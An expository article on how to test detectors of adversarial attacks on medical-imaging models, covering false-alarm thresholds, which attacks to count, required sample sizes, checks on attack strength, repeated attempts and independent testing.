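Nobody knows in advance what real attacks will look like, so the threshold has to be set using clean images. This fixes the false-alarm rate exactly only for the images used. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) set its threshold this way, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate, and got between 5.1% and 5.6% on 2,000 new images. Lower false-alarm rates require many more clean images. With 1,000 clean images, even a threshold at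 the highest score gives a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 1,000, so 1,000 images are too few to set a threshold for 1 in 10,000.

Freezing the system stops the testers from adjusting it until the results look good. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, for example, chose their noise level using the test images, which probably made their rates somewhat too favourable. The freeze applies only to the defence, and the testers should keep strengthening the attack until they can improve it no further.

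Tramèr and colleagues began each attack by reading the defence's description for possible weaknesses. They then wrote an objective for the attack, ran the attack, and revised it based on the result. For a detector, the objective has to reward both a wrong finding and a low suspicion score. *GraphRectify* (2026), also by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, uses such objectives and gives every detector the same test images and random starting points, so that luck in the attack can't explain a difference between detectors.

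The attack also has to run through the whole system, including any image compression. Compression can leave the attacker without a useful gradient, but if the compression barely changes the image, Carlini and colleagues' guidelines suggest running it as usual and ignoring it when calculating the gradient.

The reported rates should come from the frozen threshold, because that is the setting a user would run, and rates read off a curve afterwards can differ. On CIFAR-10 photographs, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector caught 38.8% of PGD attacks at the point on the curve where the false-alarm rate is 5%. With the thresholds they had set beforehand, one for each kind of object, it caught 42.8% at a false-alarm rate of about 5.6%. The curve is still worth publishing, since it shows a hospital how a different threshold would change both rates.

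### Which attacks to count

Suppose that testers try to alter 1,000 X-rays. The diagnostic model misreads 60 of them before any attack. Of the other 940, the attack reverses the finding on 700 and fails on 240. The model had originally been confident about 500 of the 700. The same detector can then have four detection rates, depending on which attacks the testers count:

| Attacks counted | Number | Flagged | Detection rate |
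|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 1,000 | 715 | 71.5% |
| Attempts on images the model first read correctly | 940 | 700 | 74.5% |
| Attacks that fooled the model | 700 | 640 | 91.4% |
| Attacks that fooled the model in confident cases | 500 | 490 | 98.0% |

The 71.5% rate understates the detector's performance because it counts 180 failed attacks as misses, although they did no harm. Leaving out the uncertain cases, which are often the easiest to attack, makes the 98.0% rate too high. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's results ranged from 86.1% for all cases to 98.0% for confident ones. For a risk analysis, the 91.4% rate is the most useful of the four because it is the chance of catching an attack that would otherwise have changed the finding.

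Even that figure can mislead if the number of failed attacks is missing. Suppose detector A is so hard to evade that attackers can fool the model on only 100 of 1,000 images, and A flags none of those 100. With detector B, they fool the model on all 1,000 images, and B flags 850. B's detection rate is 85% and A's is 0%, but 150 harmful images get past B and only 100 get past A. Testers should therefore also report the share of attempts that both fool the model and pass the detector. In the table's example, that share is 60 of 1,000, or 6%.

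Tramèr recommends reporting the robust risk with detection, which is calculated over all test cases. In the example, 880 of the 1,000 X-rays are safe under attack, because the detector flags 640 of the altered versions and the model reads another 240 correctly. If the detector also flags 30 of these 880 X-rays in their unaltered form, the robust accuracy with detection is 850 of 1,000, or 85%, and the robust risk is 15%.

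Whether a test counts failed attacks matters less when nearly every attack succeeds. Vashagh and Razavi-Far counted only successful attacks, but at least 96.4% of their attacks succeeded. In Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's tests, DeepFool reversed only 62.6% of the InceptionV3 models' findings, so discarding the failures removed more than a third of the attempts.

### How many images a test needs

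A detector that catches all of 20 attacks may still miss one attack in ten, since a detector with a true rate of 90% has a 12% chance of doing that well. In general, a detector with a true detection rate d catches all of n independent attacks with probability dⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is at least 99%, testers need an n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 5%. The smallest is 299. The same calculation for clean images gives the number needed to support a false-alarm rate. Each error raises the number considerably:

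| Claim, at 95% confidence | Images with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Detection rate at least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| False-alarm rate at most 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| False-alarm rate at most 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

Doctors have a shortcut for tests with no errors. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that after n operations with no complications, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. For tests with errors, Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, explains how to calculate exact limits. His summary gives 29 trials with no failures, or 46 with one, as enough for 95% reliability at 90% confidence. Those numbers fit 90% reliability at 95% confidence, so he seems to have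 swapped the percentages.

A detector needs a true detection rate well above the stated rate to have a good chance of passing such a test. If its true rate is 99.5%, it has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 attacks. At 99.9%, the chance is 74%. A manufacturer would do better to plan a larger test that allows a few misses. If the detection rate and the false-alarm rate must both hold with 95% confidence overall, a simple method is to test each at 97.5%. For limits of 99% and 0.1%, that takes 368 adversarial and 3,688 clean images, with no errors on either set.

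Medical test sets are often large enough to support a claim about detection but far too small to support one about rare false alarms. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tested on 624 chest X-rays and 640 retinal photographs. A detector that raised no false alarms on 624 clean X-rays would support a claim of at most about 1 false alarm in 209. Their detector flagged an average of 18 or 19 X-rays (3.0%), and the upper limit on the false-alarm rate for 19 is about 4.4%. Even the whole collection of 5,856 X-rays, including those used for training, could support a false-alarm rate no lower than about 1 in 1,950. The brain CT test by Yao and colleagues had only about 75 scans, so catching every attack would support a detection rate of 96%.

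Clean images, however, are easy to get. A hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year could run the detector without acting on its alarms and collect 30,000 results in under four months. If an attacker had altered a few of those scans, the detector's correct alarms would count as false ones, making the measured false-alarm rate slightly too high.

### What a confidence limit does not cover

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook, notes that these calculations require independent trials with a constant chance of error. Slices from one patient's CT scan aren't independent because they share the patient's anatomy, the scanner and its settings. A detector that misses an attack on one slice will therefore probably miss it on the next.

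Suppose a test has 300 slices, 30 from each of 10 patients, and the detector catches every attack. If the slices were independent, this would support a detection rate of 99%. If the detector always gives the same result for all of a patient's slices, the test has only 10 independent results, which support a rate of 74%. The rate the test supports is somewhere in between, but testers can't work out where from a test without any misses. They can avoid the problem by using one slice from each patient, or by counting patients instead of slices and treating a patient as missed if an attack on any slice goes undetected. Similarly, running four attacks on the same 100 images does not give 400 independent results.

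A confidence limit also applies only to the attacks in the test. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's 38.8% is an average over three trained versions of their detector, each tested on 1,000 successful PGD attacks, so the random choice of images would shift it by no more than about three percentage points either way. The same detector caught only 2.7% of Carlini-Wagner attacks. Testing ten thousand more PGD images would have narrowed the limits around 38.8% but would not have shown how few Carlini-Wagner attacks the detector catches.

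A test that tries alterations at random is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion trials. An attacker who searches for the failure may find it quickly, so the testers have to search for it too.

### Checking that the attack was strong enough

A high detection rate may only mean that the attack was bad. Carlini and colleagues list checks that can reveal this, and these are the most useful for a detector:

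- **Remove the limit on changes.** Success should then reach 100%, because the attacker could simply substitute another patient's scan that has a different finding and doesn't set off the detector. If success stays lower, the attack has a fault.
- **Raise the budget in stages.** A larger budget should never lower the success rate.
- **Double the number of steps.** If more attacks succeed, the search had stopped too early. The three multi-step attacks in *GraphRectify* used 20, 40 and 100 steps, while the guidelines say that attacks on CIFAR-10 can need up to 1,000.
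- **Compare strong attacks with weak ones.** Attacks with many steps should beat one-step attacks, and attacks that use the system's gradients should beat those that only observe its answers.
- **Switch off the randomness.** If a detector adds noise, the testers should first attack it with one fixed noise pattern. If that fails, the attack probably isn't working. Once it succeeds, they can bring the randomness back and average over many patterns.
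- **Attack something weak.** A new attack should succeed against an unprotected model or a detector that others have already broken.

Testers should also use attacks that differ substantially. Many medical tests include both BIM and PGD, which are nearly identical, so the second adds little.

Testers should then combine the attacks by taking the worst result for each image. Suppose three attacks on the same 100 images each get 10 past the detector, a different 10 each time. The detection rate is 90% against each attack, but an attacker who can try all three gets 30 images through, so the combined rate is 70%. Carlini and colleagues find that the combined result is often close to that of the strongest single attack, but testers can't know whether this holds for their detector without calculating it.

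Software can do some of the checking. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposes six automatic indicators that an attack's search has gone wrong, gives a procedure for fixing each problem, and tests them on more than 15 models. But a search can run correctly and still have the wrong objective. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every check on their own checklist.

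### Repeated attempts

A detection rate normally describes one attempt per image, but an attacker may try again. At a detection rate of 95%, 14 independent attempts give a better than even chance that at least one gets past the detector (1 − 0.95¹⁴ is 51%). Reaching a better than even chance takes 69 attempts at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. A 95% detection rate could mean that every attempt fails on 95% of patients' scans and succeeds on the other 5%. Trying again on the same patient would then not help, but an attacker who doesn't care which patient is affected would soon find a scan that works. An attacker who can see the alarms may also learn from each failure and need fewer than 14 attempts. If the detector adds fresh noise each time, even an identical file may pass on a second try.

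The calculation also assumes that the hospital doesn't react. At a detection rate of 95%, the attacker sets off an average of 19 alarms before the first success. If the hospital cut off the source after three alarms, the attacker's chance of success would be 14%. To do that, the hospital would have to recognize that the three alarms came from the same source, even though they arrive among many false ones.

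Some detectors look for such series. The method in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) first searches for series of similar images, then examines how the model's probabilities change over each series to decide whether it is an attack. The first stage can produce many false alarms because the second filters them out. In a hospital, the first stage would probably also pick up neighbouring CT slices and repeat scans. The method also does not help against an attacker who practises on a private copy of the system.

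Testers can measure the effect directly by allowing a fixed number of attempts per image, say 20, and counting the image as missed if any attempt gets past the detector.

### Sites, scanners and updates

An overall false-alarm rate can be low even when the rate for one scanner is high. Suppose a detector flags 27 of 2,700 clean scans from a hospital's old scanners and 63 of 300 from a new one. The overall rate is 3%, but the rate on the new scanner is 21%. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska used retinal photographs from three cameras but don't report results for each camera. Their chest X-rays were all of children, so the rates for those X-rays may not apply to adults.

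Testing every combination of site, scanner and patient group soon becomes impractical. Three sites with four scanners each and two patient groups make 24 combinations, and supporting a false-alarm rate of 0.1% in each would take 71,880 clean images, even if the detector raised no false alarms. A reasonable compromise is to test each scanner and each patient group separately, rather than every combination, and to look more closely where the rates differ. Results for healthy and ill patients should always be kept separate, because false alarms and misses harm them differently.

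Updating a detector can invalidate earlier test results. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their system three times with different random starting values, and its detection rate on CIFAR-10 varied with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. Testing on 1,000 images would account for a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. If retraining with the same method can change the rate that much, a test of one trained version is weak evidence of the next version's rate.

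How much of the test to repeat depends on what changed. A new scanner requires new clean images and perhaps a new threshold. Changing the threshold changes the detection rate, so the testers have to measure it again. After retraining the model or the detector, they have to set the threshold again and make new attacks. The adversarial images from the previous test aren't enough, because they were made to fool the old version and are only a fixed attack against the new one. A newly published attack method is also a reason to test again, even if the product hasn't changed.

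### Who should run the test

Developers should attack their own detectors first, since they know them best, but their results aren't enough to support a stated rate. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, although nearly all the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. A developer who has spent months on a detector easily takes a failed attack as a sign of strength, and a manufacturer also loses money if the attack works. Carlini and colleagues write that outside tests would still be valuable even if every developer followed all their advice. In 2019 they counted one paper re-testing existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

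Outside testers need the actual trained model and detector, and a simple way to run the whole system on an image. Without these, they have to rebuild the system from a description. In one large re-evaluation of defences in 2018, the team spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues want developers to publish everything. A manufacturer that won't publish could still give the system to testers under a confidentiality agreement.

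A hospital can measure false alarms itself, because it has the scanners and the patients. Few hospitals have anyone who can design an adaptive attack, so most will have to rely on a university group, a specialist company or a public laboratory to measure the detection rate. Those testers may find no successful attack because they lack skill, or because the manufacturer is paying them and they don't try hard. One way to check is to have them also attack a second detector with a known weakness, without telling them which detector it is. If they fail to break that one, their failure to break the manufacturer's detector is only weak evidence that it can resist attack.
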